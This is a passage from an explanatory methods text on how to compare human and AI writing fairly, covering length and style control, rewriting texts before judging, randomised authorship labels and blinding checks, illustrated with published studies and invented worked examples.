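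A judge can also seem unaffected by style because it gives everything nearly the same score. Style shifted the scores of OpenReviewer, a model trained to review papers, by only 0.078 points when it also had background literature to read, but in that test it never scored a stronger idea above a weaker one. Asking the general-purpose judges to consider the influence of style before scoring didn't make them less sensitive to it. Adding a small model that described the style to the judges worked better. They then scored a plainly written strong idea above a hyped weak one 89.9% of the time, up from 55.4%, but the average shift from style alone fell only from 0.566 to 0.501.

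All these judges were models. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) ran a similar test with both models and people in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*. They exaggerated one trait of an answer at a time: length, list formatting, jargon, vagueness or agreement with the user. For each trait, three people compared the two versions of 100 answers. The model judges chose the version with lists 89.5% of the time and the longer version 60.1%. Overall, the models disagreed with the majority of the people in 39.4% of comparisons.

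People liked lists about as much as the models did, but on average the five traits slightly reduced an answer's chance of winning people's votes. The models that Bharadwaj and colleagues used as general evaluators differed from people most on length and vagueness. So changing only the style clearly changes model judges' verdicts, and formatting seems to change people's too. There is less evidence that people reward length for its own sake. If they don't, part of the length coefficient in Arena's votes probably comes from the content of the longer answers.

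### When length carries substance

The bicycle answer that includes a measurement would be better, but longer, if it also explained how to check the rear cogs. If the longer answer wins more votes, the formula attributes the extra votes to length and removes them.

In the worked example, γ was 0.25. Suppose that 0.10 of this comes from voters liking length itself and 0.15 from the useful content that longer answers tend to contain. A correct adjustment would subtract only 0.10 from A's log-odds of 0.41, leaving 0.31, or a win rate of 58%. Style control subtracts the full 0.25 and gives 54%. The split can't be determined from the votes alone. LMSYS acknowledged this problem in 2024, noting that step-by-step reasoning can make an answer both longer and better. It said it hoped to run randomised trials.

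*JudgmentBench* (2026) deliberately generated outputs of different quality, and the better output was longer in 99.3% of the pairs. Human judges chose the better output only 66.9% of the time, so they were not simply picking the longer text. But adjusting for length would remove almost all the difference in quality that they noticed. *JudgmentBench* later had the same judges compare the excellent outputs with new ones written to be longer. It concluded that its calculation still could not separate a bias towards length from the value of the content.

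Adjustment can also understate the advantage of capable models. In *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses* (2026), the link between a model's benchmark scores and how much people liked its answers fell by about half after adjustment for each answer's characteristics, which included accuracy as well as style. The researchers suggest that capable models win partly because their answers are more accurate and better formatted. Adjusting for everything a good model does well will make it look hardly better than the rest.

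The same study shows that the effect of length varies between prompts. An answer one standard deviation longer than its rival would win 60% of the votes for some prompts and 66% for others. Arena's single coefficient, γ, averages over these differences, so it corrects too much for length on some prompts and too little on others.

A defender of the method can reply that unadjusted votes are wrong too. *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026) found that the winning answers to clinical questions were systematically longer, even when they were no better on the criteria that matter for safety. A hospital that used such votes to choose a system would be choosing partly on length. Publishing both rankings also gives readers a range. If a liking for length explains between none and all of γ, A's proper win rate in the worked example is between 54% and 60%. It would be above 60% if people actually dislike padding,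 as the results of Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest they might.

Arena's formula adjusts only for the features it includes, and it has no term for favoured words such as "tapestry", for dry wit or for invented quotations. If most of a model's answers show one of these habits, any votes it gains or loses as a result become part of its strength, β. So do any votes it gains or loses because visitors recognise it and have an opinion of the company behind it. Arena removed one such influence in 2025 by adding a term for tone, but it can only add terms for features that somebody has thought of and can measure.

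### When one source always writes more

No formula can correct a comparison of human and model writing for length if the two sets of texts don't overlap in length. Suppose every model text has 400 to 600 words and every human text has 100 to 200. The model's text is then 200 to 500 words longer in every pair, so the votes can't show how often the model would win if the texts were equally long.

The evaluator can still measure how the win rate changes within the available range and extend the trend to zero. The invented figures below show three ways to extend it, and all three fit the votes perfectly.

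| Model's text longer by | Votes for the model | Each extra word has the same effect | The first 200 extra words matter most | The first 200 extra words have no effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 words | 75% | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 350 words | 70% | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| 200 words | 65% | 65% | 65% | 65% |
| 0 words | No such pairs | 57% | 50% | 65% |

Depending on what we assume about the effect of length, the model is slightly better than people, no better, or clearly better. The standard formula gives 57%, perhaps with a narrow margin of error, because it assumes that the effect of length follows a straight line. More votes would narrow the margin without testing that assumption. If every model text had 500 words and every human text 150, even assuming a straight line would not separate the effect of length from that of source, and the votes would show only the two combined.

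The Healink study may have come close to this, if its busy doctors wrote much shorter replies than the AI system did.

Dubois and colleagues showed that adjusting for length can badly inflate a win rate when length and quality are correlated. They cut most of GPT-4's answers to a few characters and left intact only those that were much better than the comparison model's answers and about as long. The unadjusted win rate was 3.7%, as expected for answers that were mostly fragments. The length-adjusted rate was 25.9%, because the formula treated the losses as an effect of short length and predicted that longer answers would have done well. Limiting the size of the length coefficient reduced the rate to 12.2%, which was still far too high.

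They also tested a simpler method, which calculates one win rate for pairs where the model's answer is longer and another for pairs where it is shorter, then averages the two. Its results become unstable when either group is small. In the example of people and a model, the group with shorter model answers is empty.

Length and quality are easier to separate in rankings of many models, because stronger models don't always write longer answers. In AlpacaEval, the weak model Guanaco-13B wrote answers about 30% longer than those of the early GPT-4 but won only 3.5% of its comparisons, against 23.6% for GPT-4. Arena also has strong models that write briefly and weak ones that write at length, so its votes include many pairs in which the better model wrote less, and many in which the two answers were about equally long. A single model also writes more for some requests than for others. With 116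 models, *What Wins a Vote?* could separate the effect of differences between models from the effect of differences among one model's own answers.

Applying γ from Arena to human texts assumes that an extra hundred words from a person affect a judge as much as an extra hundred from a model. An evaluator can't test this with Arena's votes, because all of Arena's answers come from models. A hurried doctor's 150 words may contain most of what a chatbot writes in 500, or may leave out half of it. To find out how much of the model's lead over people comes from length, the evaluator needs to collect some human texts of 400 words or more, or some model texts of 200 or fewer, before the judges vote.

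## Rewriting and reformatting texts before they are judged

Normalisation changes the texts before anyone judges them, so that human and model writing appear in the same form, whereas style control adjusts the votes. It ranges from showing both texts in the same font to rewriting every sentence. Heavier editing hides more clues to the source, but it also gives the editor more chances to change what a text says.

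### The same display

The least invasive method is to show every text in the same font and layout, without logos or filenames that reveal the source. This is unlikely to damage the content, but it leaves every word, heading and list in place, and these can also reveal the source.

*Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* used this method to compare four AI systems (OpenEvidence, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8) with one another, not with people. The 620 main questions came from doctors using OpenEvidence, an AI tool for clinicians. For each question, a physician in the relevant specialty saw two unnamed answers side by side in identical formatting. A total of 149 physicians took part.

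Because citations can identify a system, the researchers randomly assigned about two-thirds of the physicians to see the text alone and made those ratings the primary result. The other third also saw the citations, and their ratings were secondary. The table shows OpenEvidence's win difference, the percentage of comparisons it won minus the percentage it lost. The last four rows combine ratings from both groups.

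| Comparisons | Accuracy | Source quality | Verifiability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text only | 25 | 39 | 26 |
| Text with citations | 36 | 59 | 60 |
| Physicians with an OpenEvidence account | 34 | 47 | 41 |
| Physicians without an account | 23 | 44 | 34 |
| OpenEvidence's answer was longer | 36 | 56 | 44 |
| OpenEvidence's answer was shorter | 17 | 31 | 28 |

OpenEvidence's lead on accuracy was 11 points larger when citations were visible. Citations don't change whether a claim is true, so some physicians may have recognised the tool or found the same claims more convincing with references. Some of the increase could also be chance, as the confidence intervals overlap. The lead on verifiability more than doubled, as it should with good citations, because they let a doctor check the answer. Hiding the citations improved the blinding, but it also removed a useful part of a clinical tool from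 the comparison.

Physicians with OpenEvidence accounts favoured it more than other physicians did. They may have recognised its style, or they may have opened an account because they like that kind of answer. The study does not report testing whether physicians could guess which answers were OpenEvidence's, which would have helped to separate these explanations. OpenEvidence also ran the survey and paid the physicians, although none of the paper's authors are affiliated with it.

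Answers shown in a common display also kept each system's habits of layout and length. In the paper's example, one answer explains a set of blood tests in full sentences, while the other lists them with short notes after dashes. GPT-5.5 wrote the shorter answer in 83% of its pairs, so a physician could have learned to recognise its answers by length alone. When models judged the same text-only answers, GPT-5.5 strongly favoured its own, which the physicians had ranked last.

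### Plain text and matched length

An evaluator can go further and strip out headings, bullet points, bold type and unusual characters. This removes formatting habits, including the curly quotation marks and spaced dashes that help models tell one company's text from another's, but vocabulary, sentence structure and length remain.

The harm done by removing formatting depends on how much readers need it. A tenancy agreement without numbered clauses can't refer the tenant to clause 4.2, and a doctor will find twelve blood tests more easily in a list than in a paragraph. Stripping the bullet points from a list also leaves fragments, from which a judge can still guess that it was a list. It is safer to ask every writer for plain paragraphs from the start, as was done with CaBot's model.

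Length can also be matched before or after writing. A word limit set in advance lets each writer decide what to leave out, but someone has to enforce it because models often write more than they are asked to. If an editor trims the texts afterwards, the editor decides instead. Cutting the hedged bicycle answer from 80 words to 30 might leave room for the derailleur or the advice to see a mechanic, but probably not both. Lengthening the clipped answer would be worse, because the editor would have to add either padding or facts the writer never gave.

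Matching texts by length removes length as a cue but leaves wording as one, and it can also change which source wins. In the clinical study, GPT-5.5's win difference for completeness was +29 points when its answer was longer and −41 when it was shorter. If even part of that swing comes from what the longer answers included, a tight length limit would hide the advantage of a more thorough source.

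### A shared template

A template gives every writer the same sections to fill in. This removes differences in organisation and makes a source less likely to leave out a whole category of information, but it doesn't change the wording or quality of what they write in each section. A template can also do harm by making writers fill in sections they would sensibly have omitted and by hiding differences in how well they organise their work.

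The fullest early example of combining a template with rewriting is *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (2024), in which Si, Yang and Hashimoto tested whether a model could propose research as original as an expert's. They recruited 49 researchers in natural language processing, the study of how computers handle language, to write one proposal each. For every human proposal, a system built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote one on the same broad topic, such as reducing factual errors, so that differences in topic preference could not decide the result.

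This produced three conditions of 49 ideas each: the human ideas, the AI ideas that the system ranked highest, and AI ideas that one of the researchers picked from the system's output. The two AI conditions shared 17 ideas. The human and AI writers all followed the same template and had the same example. The template had sections for a title, the problem, the motivation, the method, a step-by-step experiment plan, test cases and a fallback plan.

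A panel of 79 expert reviewers then wrote 298 reviews without being told the sources, scoring each idea from 1 to 10.

| Condition | Novelty | Excitement | Feasibility | Overall | Average words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human ideas | 4.84 | 4.55 | 6.61 | 4.68 | 902 |
| AI ideas | 5.64 | 5.19 | 6.34 | 4.85 | 1,186 |
| AI ideas picked by a researcher | 5.81 | 5.46 | 6.44 | 5.34 | 1,174 |

Reviewers rated the AI ideas as more novel in both conditions, and the difference was statistically significant whether the researchers analysed the scores by review, by idea or by reviewer. The differences in feasibility could be due to chance. The human ideas may not have been the experts' best, since 37 of the 49 writers came up with theirs on the spot. The reviewers saw only proposals, some of which researchers later carried out.

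### Rewriting everything with one model

Before the reviews, Si and colleagues had a language model rewrite every proposal in the same style. They told it to correct formatting, replace informal wording and keep the meaning. Such rewriting removes cues like slang, misspellings and individual punctuation habits, and it removes more cues than any of the lighter methods. It leaves the ideas and most of the length, because a model that may not add or drop details can't cut 1,186 words to 902.

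It also left the names of the proposed methods, which the model was not allowed to change. Claude's early ideas on one topic included "Fractal Uncertainty Decomposition" and "Quantum Superposition Prompting". A reviewer who had read a few such names might recognise the next one. A grand name could also make an idea seem more original than it is, so the names may have raised the novelty scores directly.

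The rewriting deliberately made some small changes to content. The model updated any mention of Claude or Llama to the latest version and removed numbered citations. The version updates may have hidden a clue to the source, since a language model may propose experiments on outdated systems, but a reviewer could fairly have counted using outdated systems as a flaw.

The paper's first author read every human proposal after the rewriting and confirmed that no content was missing, which is more care than most evaluations take. However, the paper describes no such check for the AI proposals, and checking for missing content would not reveal whether the model had made a muddled explanation clearer. The first author also knew which proposals were human and, as the paper discloses, had expected the AI ideas to do better.

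Si and colleagues ran a small study of whether expert judges could recognise the source after the rewriting, and the judges were correct 50% of the time. A study this small can't rule out much. With 40 guesses, for instance, the 95% confidence interval around 50% would run from about 35% to 65%. The 79 reviewers were not asked to guess, so it is unknown whether they could recognise the source.

The novelty scores suggest that an informed judge could have beaten 50%. The gap of 0.8 points between the human and AI ideas is about 0.45 standard deviations. If the scores follow a bell curve, a judge who knew that the AI ideas tended to be more novel could use novelty alone to identify the source of a single proposal about 59% of the time.

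The reviewers' comments still give some reason to trust the result. In 80 of the 298 reviews, they linked to existing papers to explain why an idea was not new, a judgement that depends on substance. They also criticised AI ideas for vague plans and unsuitable datasets, and described human ideas as practical but often small steps beyond existing work, differences that rewriting the sentences would not remove.

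### How much of the signal is in the wording

*Frontier models need only one text*, by Desai and colleagues, tests how well a model can disguise a writer. They asked Gemini 4 Argon to make the style of human texts harder to identify while keeping the meaning, then asked other runs of Argon and Claude Opus 5.5 to name the authors. For peer reviews, most of which had never been public, the two models' accuracy fell from about 41% to 15%. For research papers, Opus's accuracy fell only from 35% to 31%, presumably because a paper's subject and methods reveal so much about who wrote it.

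Paraphrasing is less effective at hiding whether the author was a model at all. A model's paraphrases of AI articles did not fool Russell and colleagues' expert readers, partly because the paraphrases still contained words that models favour. If one model rewrites both the human and the AI texts, the human texts gain those words too, and everything looks machine-written.

In *IDEALENS* (Rajendhran, Choi and colleagues, 2026), the detector Pangram 4 flagged 94% of students' essays as AI after a model rewrote them while keeping their content, and 55% after a model made only minor corrections. After such rewriting, judges would attribute almost as many human texts as model texts to a model. This shrinks the bias b(p − q), as undisclosed use of models by human writers does.

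Rajendhran and colleagues also built IdeaLens, a detector that is meant to identify who came up with a document's ideas, regardless of who wrote the sentences. A language model reduces the document to an outline, which IdeaLens then judges. Each point in the outline has a role, such as "evidence" or "rebuttal", and a short description. For training, the researchers had one model paraphrase the outlines of about a million web documents, so that IdeaLens could not learn from wording left over from the originals.

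They measured the effect of that paraphrasing on 1,000 documents. Each score below is the chance that a detector rates a random AI text as more AI-like than a random human one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

| Detector | What it read | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Pangram 4 | Original document | 0.935 |
| Pangram 4 | Outline | 0.878 |
| Pangram 4 | Paraphrased outline | 0.733 |
| IdeaLens | Paraphrased outline | 0.995 |

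Paraphrasing removed much of what Pangram relies on, but IdeaLens still separated the two sources almost perfectly. The labels came from an older version of Pangram, and IdeaLens had trained on outlines and labels of the same kind, so it might do worse on unfamiliar texts. Even so, the large difference between the last two rows is hard to explain unless the ideas themselves help reveal the source.

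The paraphrases kept the general meaning, according to software that scores how similar two texts are. They scored 0.93 against their own originals and 0.39 against unrelated outlines. Such a score can miss changes that matter to an expert. In one example about US government debt, "backdoor monetary easing" became "a covert form of economic stimulation". Monetary easing is a specific kind of policy, so an economist might reasonably mark the paraphrase down for being vague.

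### Having people rewrite everything

The most drastic method is to give people only the content of each text and have them rewrite it from scratch. This should remove the words and sentence patterns typical of a model, as well as the original human writer's habits, but it leaves the facts, arguments and plot. It is slow and expensive, and rewriters may misunderstand the original, improve it or add their own ideas.

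For one source in the TwiceTold dataset, Rajendhran and colleagues had people rewrite a model's stories from outlines. GPT-5.6 Sol wrote stories of about 500 words, and a model turned them into outlines. Seventeen computer science students and faculty members, working in person, then wrote 50 stories from the outlines without seeing the originals.

Detectors that analyse prose rarely flagged the stories as AI when the wording was human. Pangram 4 flagged 8% of the new stories, probably because they contained names that models often use, such as Mara. ProseLens, which has the same design and training documents as IdeaLens but was trained on full texts, flagged none. IdeaLens attributed the ideas to AI in 68% of the stories (95% confidence interval 54% to 79%), compared with 96% of the model's originals. Most of the stories it missed had elements of fantasy or science fiction, and the writers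 had generally added events or details of the invented world.

Desai and colleagues gave the same 50 stories to general-purpose models and asked separately who had the ideas and who wrote the prose. The last column shows how often each detector wrongly attributed the ideas to AI in 229 documents whose ideas and prose both came from people.

| Detector | Ideas attributed to AI | Prose attributed to a person | False alarms about ideas |
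|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 98% | 100% | 0% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 72% | 96% | 0% |
| IdeaLens | 68% | – | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 64% | 100% | 0.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 62% | 100% | 0.4% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 58% | 56% | 13.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 40% | 76% | 0.4% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 30% | 100% | 0.4% |

Fable identified the model's ideas in 49 of the 50 stories and correctly judged that people had written all 50. For a story about a lantern and a firefly, it cited the stock plot and closing moral as signs of an AI's idea, and the phrase "mistook greatness with size" as a sign of a human writer. Argon identified the model's ideas in only 15 stories. That difference is too large to be due to chance, even with so few stories, so the same rewriting can hide the source from one judge but not another.

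A judge's verdict can also depend on how much of a text it reads. IdeaLens flagged only 6% of the stories when it read them in full instead of in outline, perhaps because the full versions included details that the human writers had added. Fable also read the full stories but was not misled by them.

These results cover short stories based on one model's ideas, and every judge was a machine. Nobody gave the 17 writers outlines of human stories, so the results don't show whether writing from an outline makes any story seem like AI. It is also unknown whether human judges could do what Fable did, though some probably could, since Russell and colleagues' experts often mentioned a lack of originality when they identified AI articles.

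Rewriting can therefore remove most of the clues in the wording, but a strong judge may still identify the source from the ideas. Some of the remaining clues are differences in quality. Rajendhran and colleagues found that IdeaLens associates AI with details that could apply to any similar subject, claims that go beyond the evidence, and missing drawbacks. A good judge should mark a text down for all of these. An editor who added the missing drawbacks would be doing work that the model should have done.

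### Checking a normalisation method

Before relying on rewritten texts, an evaluator can test the method on a sample in four steps:

1. **Rewrite both sources in the same way.** The rewriter should not be one of the competitors, because a model may change its own prose less than anyone else's. A human rewriter should not be told the sources.
2. **Check the meaning in both directions.** Someone who doesn't know the sources lists the claims in each original, including numbers and expressions of doubt, and looks for them in the new version. The same person also looks for claims that weren't there before. The evaluator can plant a few errors in the originals, such as a wrong notice period in a tenancy agreement, to see whether the rewriter quietly corrects them.
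3. **Run a guess test before and after.** Different judges should guess for each version, and they should score the texts before anyone asks about their source. About 200 guesses give a margin of error of 7 percentage points, or more if each judge makes many of them. The evaluator should also look at judges one by one, since opposite beliefs can cancel out.
4. **Compare the scores with those of unedited texts.** Similar groups of judges score the two versions, and no judge sees both.

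The formula for the observed gap, D = T + b(p − q), helps interpret the last step. Suppose an experiment with assigned labels has shown that judges take off 0.8 points when they believe a model wrote a text, so b = −0.8. All the figures in this example are invented.

| | Unedited texts | Rewritten texts |
|---|---|---|
| Model's lead in the scores, D | −0.10 | 0.30 |
| Blinding index, p − q | 0.70 | 0.30 |
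| Bias, b(p − q) | −0.56 | −0.24 |
| Lead without the bias, T | 0.46 | 0.54 |

The model's lead rose by 0.40 points after the rewriting. Better blinding accounts for 0.32 of that, and changes to the texts themselves account for the other 0.08. The rewriter may have lost some of the people's content, improved the model's prose or removed a style that judges liked, and the check in step 2 can help show which. If T had changed by a whole point, the evaluator would have to treat the scores as applying only to the rewritten texts.

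The index in the second column doesn't have to reach zero, since a real difference in quality would keep it higher. The law firm also needs the scores for the unedited drafts, because its clients would sign those versions.

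## Designs that do not depend on judges being blind

Judges may recognise a text's source by its ideas even after someone has rewritten every sentence. An evaluator who expects this can score something that depends little on what judges believe about the source, or measure or control that belief.

### Scoring what the work achieves

An evaluator could give each of the two bicycle answers to fifty cyclists with slipping chains and count how many fix the problem. Opinions of chatbots would not affect the count as long as the cyclists followed both answers equally carefully.

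Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, tested research ideas in this way. In their earlier study, blinded reviewers had rated AI proposals as more novel than human ones. They then recruited 43 researchers, asked which topics each preferred, and gave each a random proposal on one of them without naming its source. Nineteen received a human idea and 24 an AI idea. They spent an average of 103 hours each running the experiments and writing a short paper. They could change details such as the dataset, but not the core method. Then 58 reviewers, who also did not know the sources, wrote 181 reviews of the papers and code.

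| Score from 1 to 10 | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after | Extra loss for AI ideas |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 | 1.04 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 | 1.84 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 | 1.83 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 | 1.35 |

The AI ideas' scores fell significantly more than the human ideas' scores on all four measures. The AI ideas scored higher on every measure as proposals and lower on every measure as finished projects, although with only 43 projects the final differences could be due to chance.

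The first reviewers had to imagine how the experiments would turn out. One wrote that an AI proposal would make a solid paper "assuming the experiments are successful". The second reviewers could see that a method barely beat a simple alternative, or that the experiments lacked an obvious comparison. Some AI ideas were also too ambitious for a small project. For six of them, the researchers used an automatic evaluation instead of the planned study with human raters, but excluding those six did not change the conclusions.

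Scores for proposals were a poor guide to results in the study. The correlation between an idea's overall scores before and after it was carried out was −0.09 for AI ideas and 0.16 for human ones, so even perfectly blinded reviewers would have predicted little from the proposals. The study does not show that the first reviewers recognised the AI proposals, or that a belief about the source changed their scores, because an idea from either source can be exciting on paper and still fail.

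The fall in the AI ideas' novelty scores is harder to explain, because running an experiment does not make an idea less original. Stricter reviewers alone cannot account for it, since the human ideas' novelty scores did not fall. The way the AI proposals were written may have made them look more original than they were. People wrote all the final papers, which would have removed much of that presentation, though many of the grand names survived. Alternatively, disappointing results may have lowered scores on every measure, since the second reviewers' overall scores closely followed their other scores.

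*The Ideation Bottleneck* (2026) also separates ideas from execution, in this case for economics research. AI-generated research fell short of human research on both, by 2.23 standard deviations for ideas and 0.90 for execution. The field and the kind of comparison differ, but this result is another reason not to generalise from the AI proposals' early lead.

Outcome scoring shifts the problem of blinding to the people who carry out the ideas. Someone who spends 100 hours on an idea has time to guess its source, and may try less hard if they suspect it came from a model. Researchers given AI ideas spent 94 hours on average, compared with 113 for those given human ideas. Si and colleagues consider a difference of this size normal in a small sample, and reviewers rated the two groups almost equally for code quality and for keeping to the original idea. The review form did not ask reviewers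 to guess the source, so we don't know how blind they were.

The outcome also has to capture what matters. The maintainers in METR's study would have rejected about half of the patches that passed automated tests. Faults in a tenancy agreement may not appear until a dispute years later, and a poem has no outcome apart from what readers think of it.

### Assigning labels at random

If judges will form beliefs about who wrote a text anyway, the evaluator can assign those beliefs by telling them a source, whether true or false. Medical researchers have long used a similar method called the balanced placebo design, which *Novel study designs to investigate the placebo response* traces to experiments on caffeine, nicotine and alcohol. Half the participants get the drug and half get a placebo. Within each group, half are told the truth about what they are taking and half are told the opposite.

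For texts, the evaluator gives each one a true label, a false label or no label at random. Suppose that solicitors score tenancy agreements from 1 to 7, with these invented results:

| | Labelled as a model's | Labelled as a colleague's | No label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's drafts | 4.6 | 5.4 | 4.8 |
| Colleague's drafts | 4.1 | 4.9 | 4.8 |
| Model's lead | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

Each of the first two rows shows the label effect, with the same drafts scoring 0.8 points lower when solicitors think a model wrote them. Each labelled column shows the corrected gap, with the model ahead by 0.5 points. Solicitors hold the same belief about both sets of drafts in a labelled column, so the effect of that belief cancels out. The unlabelled drafts appear to tie only because solicitors recognised many of the model's drafts and marked them down.

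The firm can check this against a guess test. A label effect of −0.8 and a bias of −0.5 imply a blinding index of about 0.63 under the earlier bias formula. If the solicitors' guesses give a very different index, one of the assumptions is wrong.

*Beauty Is Human* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) reanalysed a poetry experiment whose data allow a correction for bias from readers' guesses about authorship. The experiment used ten poems, half by poets such as Shakespeare and Dickinson and half by ChatGPT 3.5. Readers without labels rated the AI poems 1.12 points higher on a seven-point scale. Other readers, who were told that an AI program had written the poems, rated them 0.81 points lower than readers who were given a poet's name. The unlabelled readers attributed 39% of the AI poems and 45% of the human ones to AI. The bias was therefore about −0.81 × (0.39 − 0.45), or 0.05 points in the AI's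 favour, and subtracting it leaves the AI poems 1.07 points ahead. The correction is small despite the large label effect because readers suspected both sources almost equally often.

When judges choose between two texts, the evaluator can average the results from true labels with those from swapped labels. In Haverals and Martin's experiment with Queneau's stories, this gives GPT-4 a win rate of 54.7% among human judges, close to the 55.3% it achieved without labels. This method doesn't require testing whether judges can guess the source, but it assumes that true labels shift votes as far in one direction as swapped labels shift them in the other.

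The label effect should also be similar for both sources. In Chae and colleagues' experiment, the labels moved model judges' scores by about the same amount for a judge's own selections and for other models'. By contrast, "Drug*placebo interaction effect may bias clinical trials interpretation" describes a trial of the antihistamine hydroxyzine in which the drug's effect depended partly on what participants thought they were taking. If the model's lead differed between the two labelled columns, the firm would have to report both figures.

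### When judges do not believe the label

False labels fail to correct for solicitors who recognise chatbot prose, because those solicitors will not believe that a colleague wrote it. Suppose that 30% of solicitors see through every false label and that all of them believe the true ones. The model's drafts labelled as a colleague's would then average 5.16 instead of 5.4, and the colleague's drafts labelled as a model's would average 4.34 instead of 4.1. The model's lead would shrink from 0.5 to 0.26 in both columns, and the label effect would appear to be 0.56 instead of 0.8.

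Asking participants about the label afterwards gives some idea of whether they believed it. In the hydroxyzine trial, 91% said they had believed what they were told when they took the drug, and 80% said they had believed it throughout. In *Label Over Logic?* (2026), an experiment on how people judge fallacies in comments, 82.2% of answers about the assigned source were correct, but a correct answer shows only that the person read the label, not that they believed it.

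Excluding people who fail such a check can bias the results. *Know Your Author* (Todasco and Cesare, 2026) showed 300 people one of two very short stories by Claude, with a human author's name, Claude's name or no name, and excluded 43 who could not recall the label correctly. Among those who read one of the stories under the human name, 27% failed, compared with 12% in the other groups. Some may have forgotten the name, and others may have decided that an AI wrote the story. Either way, the readers who remained in that group were no longer a random sample. *Methods in causal inference. Part 4* warns of this bias when people who fail attention checks are excluded from a randomised experiment.

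The remaining readers' scores did not differ reliably between labels, averaging 4.72 for the human name and 4.52 for Claude's. Yet they thought the human author had spent about 148 minutes on the story and Claude about 6, so many of them had clearly noticed the label. The study was too small to detect a slight penalty, but its result is a reason to measure the label effect on the kind of text being evaluated instead of using a figure from another study.

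A better remedy keeps every judge in the analysis. Chaibub Neto (2016), in *Using instrumental variables to disentangle treatment and placebo effects*, suggests that drug trials randomise two things separately: the treatment, and conversations that encourage patients to hope for improvement. Instrumental variables are a way to estimate the effect of something, such as hope, that an experimenter can influence but not fully control. The solicitors' firm could apply the same idea in three steps:

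1. Compare scores by the label shown. Changing the label on the model's drafts changes their average by 0.56 points.
2. Ask every solicitor whom she believed, and compare the answers by label. The change of label changes the share who think a model wrote the drafts from 30% to 100%, or by 0.7.
3. Divide the first number by the second. The effect of belief is 0.56/0.7 = 0.8 points.

The 30% who did not believe the false labels therefore lowered the model's lead by 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24 points, and adding this to 0.26 restores the lead of 0.5. The calculation assumes that solicitors report their beliefs accurately and that a label changes scores only by changing those beliefs. A famous author's name would break the second assumption, because the author's prestige would also affect scores. If hardly anyone believes the false labels, the divisor is close to zero and the result is too uncertain to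 use.

*Causal Inference in Studies with Functional Unmasking* proposes a similar experiment for psychedelics. Patients would receive either the psychedelic or a comparison drug, along with a harmless fish oil pill. They would be told, at random, either that the pill may strengthen any antidepressant effect or that it may weaken it. Even if what they are told only partly changes their hopes, the experiment would show how sensitive the results are to hope, though it would not isolate the drug's own effect exactly.

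Some researchers reveal the source between two ratings of the same text. In *Understanding Reader Perception Shifts upon Disclosure of AI Authorship* (2025), participants rated a text, learned that AI had generated or edited a given percentage of it, and rated it again. This design needs fewer people because it compares each reader's ratings before and after disclosure. But readers can see what the researcher is testing, and they may change their score because they think they should, or keep it to appear consistent.

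### Crossing source with style

Labels reveal the effect of a belief but not how much of a model's lead comes from polished prose. To measure that, an evaluator can take the content of human and model texts and present each in a plain and a polished form. Every judge sees a given text in only one form. In this invented example, the scores again run from 1 to 7:

| | Plain form | Polished form | Effect of polish |
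|---|---|---|---|
| Human content | 4.6 | 5.4 | +0.8 |
| Model content | 4.9 | 5.7 | +0.8 |
| Effect of model content | +0.3 | +0.3 | |

An ordinary comparison would include only two of these four cells, plain human writing at 4.6 and polished model writing at 5.7. It would show the model ahead by 1.1 points but could not separate the effect of content from that of polish. In the full table, content accounts for 0.3 points of the lead and polish for 0.8.

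Suppose instead that the polished model texts had scored 5.3. Polish would then add 0.8 points to human content but only 0.4 to model content. Model content would score 0.3 points higher than human content in plain form but 0.1 lower in polished form, so which source had better content would depend on the form. Averaging the two differences would give the model a 0.1-point lead and hide this reversal.

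The effect of polish includes any penalty or bonus that judges give because polished prose looks machine-made. The comparison of content is safer because the human and model texts share a style, so judges can't use style to tell them apart, though they can still guess from the quality of the ideas. An evaluator can separate the effect of these guesses by randomly labeling each of the four versions as human or model, but this makes eight combinations and requires many more judges.

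The rewriter should produce all four versions. If the plain human texts were originals and the polished ones were rewrites, the measured effect of polish would include any other effects of rewriting. The design also fails if polishing changes the content. For example, giving the clipped bicycle answer a more cautious tone might change how sure the cyclist feels about buying a new chain, and the columns would then differ in advice as well as style.

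*Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026) contains part of such a design. Like Chakrabarty and colleagues' experiment, it found that experts preferred human excerpts to those from prompted models, but preferred the AI excerpts once fine-tuning had removed many of the models' clichés. It lacks a set of human excerpts with the clichés added. If experts disliked those as much as the prompted models' excerpts, the clichés themselves would explain more of the switch in preference.

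### Comparing judges by their guesses

Many evaluators have no labels or rewritten versions, only scores and the judges' guesses about whether a human or a model wrote each text. They might compare the scores from judges who guessed right, guessed wrong or were unsure, and trust the scores from unsure judges most.

These groups are often tiny. In *Effects of psilocybin microdosing on awe and aesthetic experiences*, 30 people guessed after the first stage whether they had been taking small doses of a psychedelic. Of these, 20 were right, 5 were unsure and 5 were wrong. Four of the wrong guessers had taken the drug and one had taken the placebo, so a comparison of drug and placebo among them would have only one person in the placebo group.

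Szigeti, Nutt and colleagues (2023), in *The difference between ‘placebo group’ and ‘placebo control’*, developed a method that uses all the guesses. They applied it to a microdosing trial in which participants put their own doses in opaque capsules and used empty capsules as placebos. Participants guessed correctly what they had taken 72% of the time. The method estimates what the trial would have found if they had been right only half the time:

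1. Sort the scores into four groups according to what people took and what they guessed.
2. Estimate how the scores are distributed within each group.
3. Draw a new sample at random from these estimates, half from the groups that guessed right and half from those that guessed wrong.
4. Compare the drug with the placebo in the new sample, and average the result over 100 samples.

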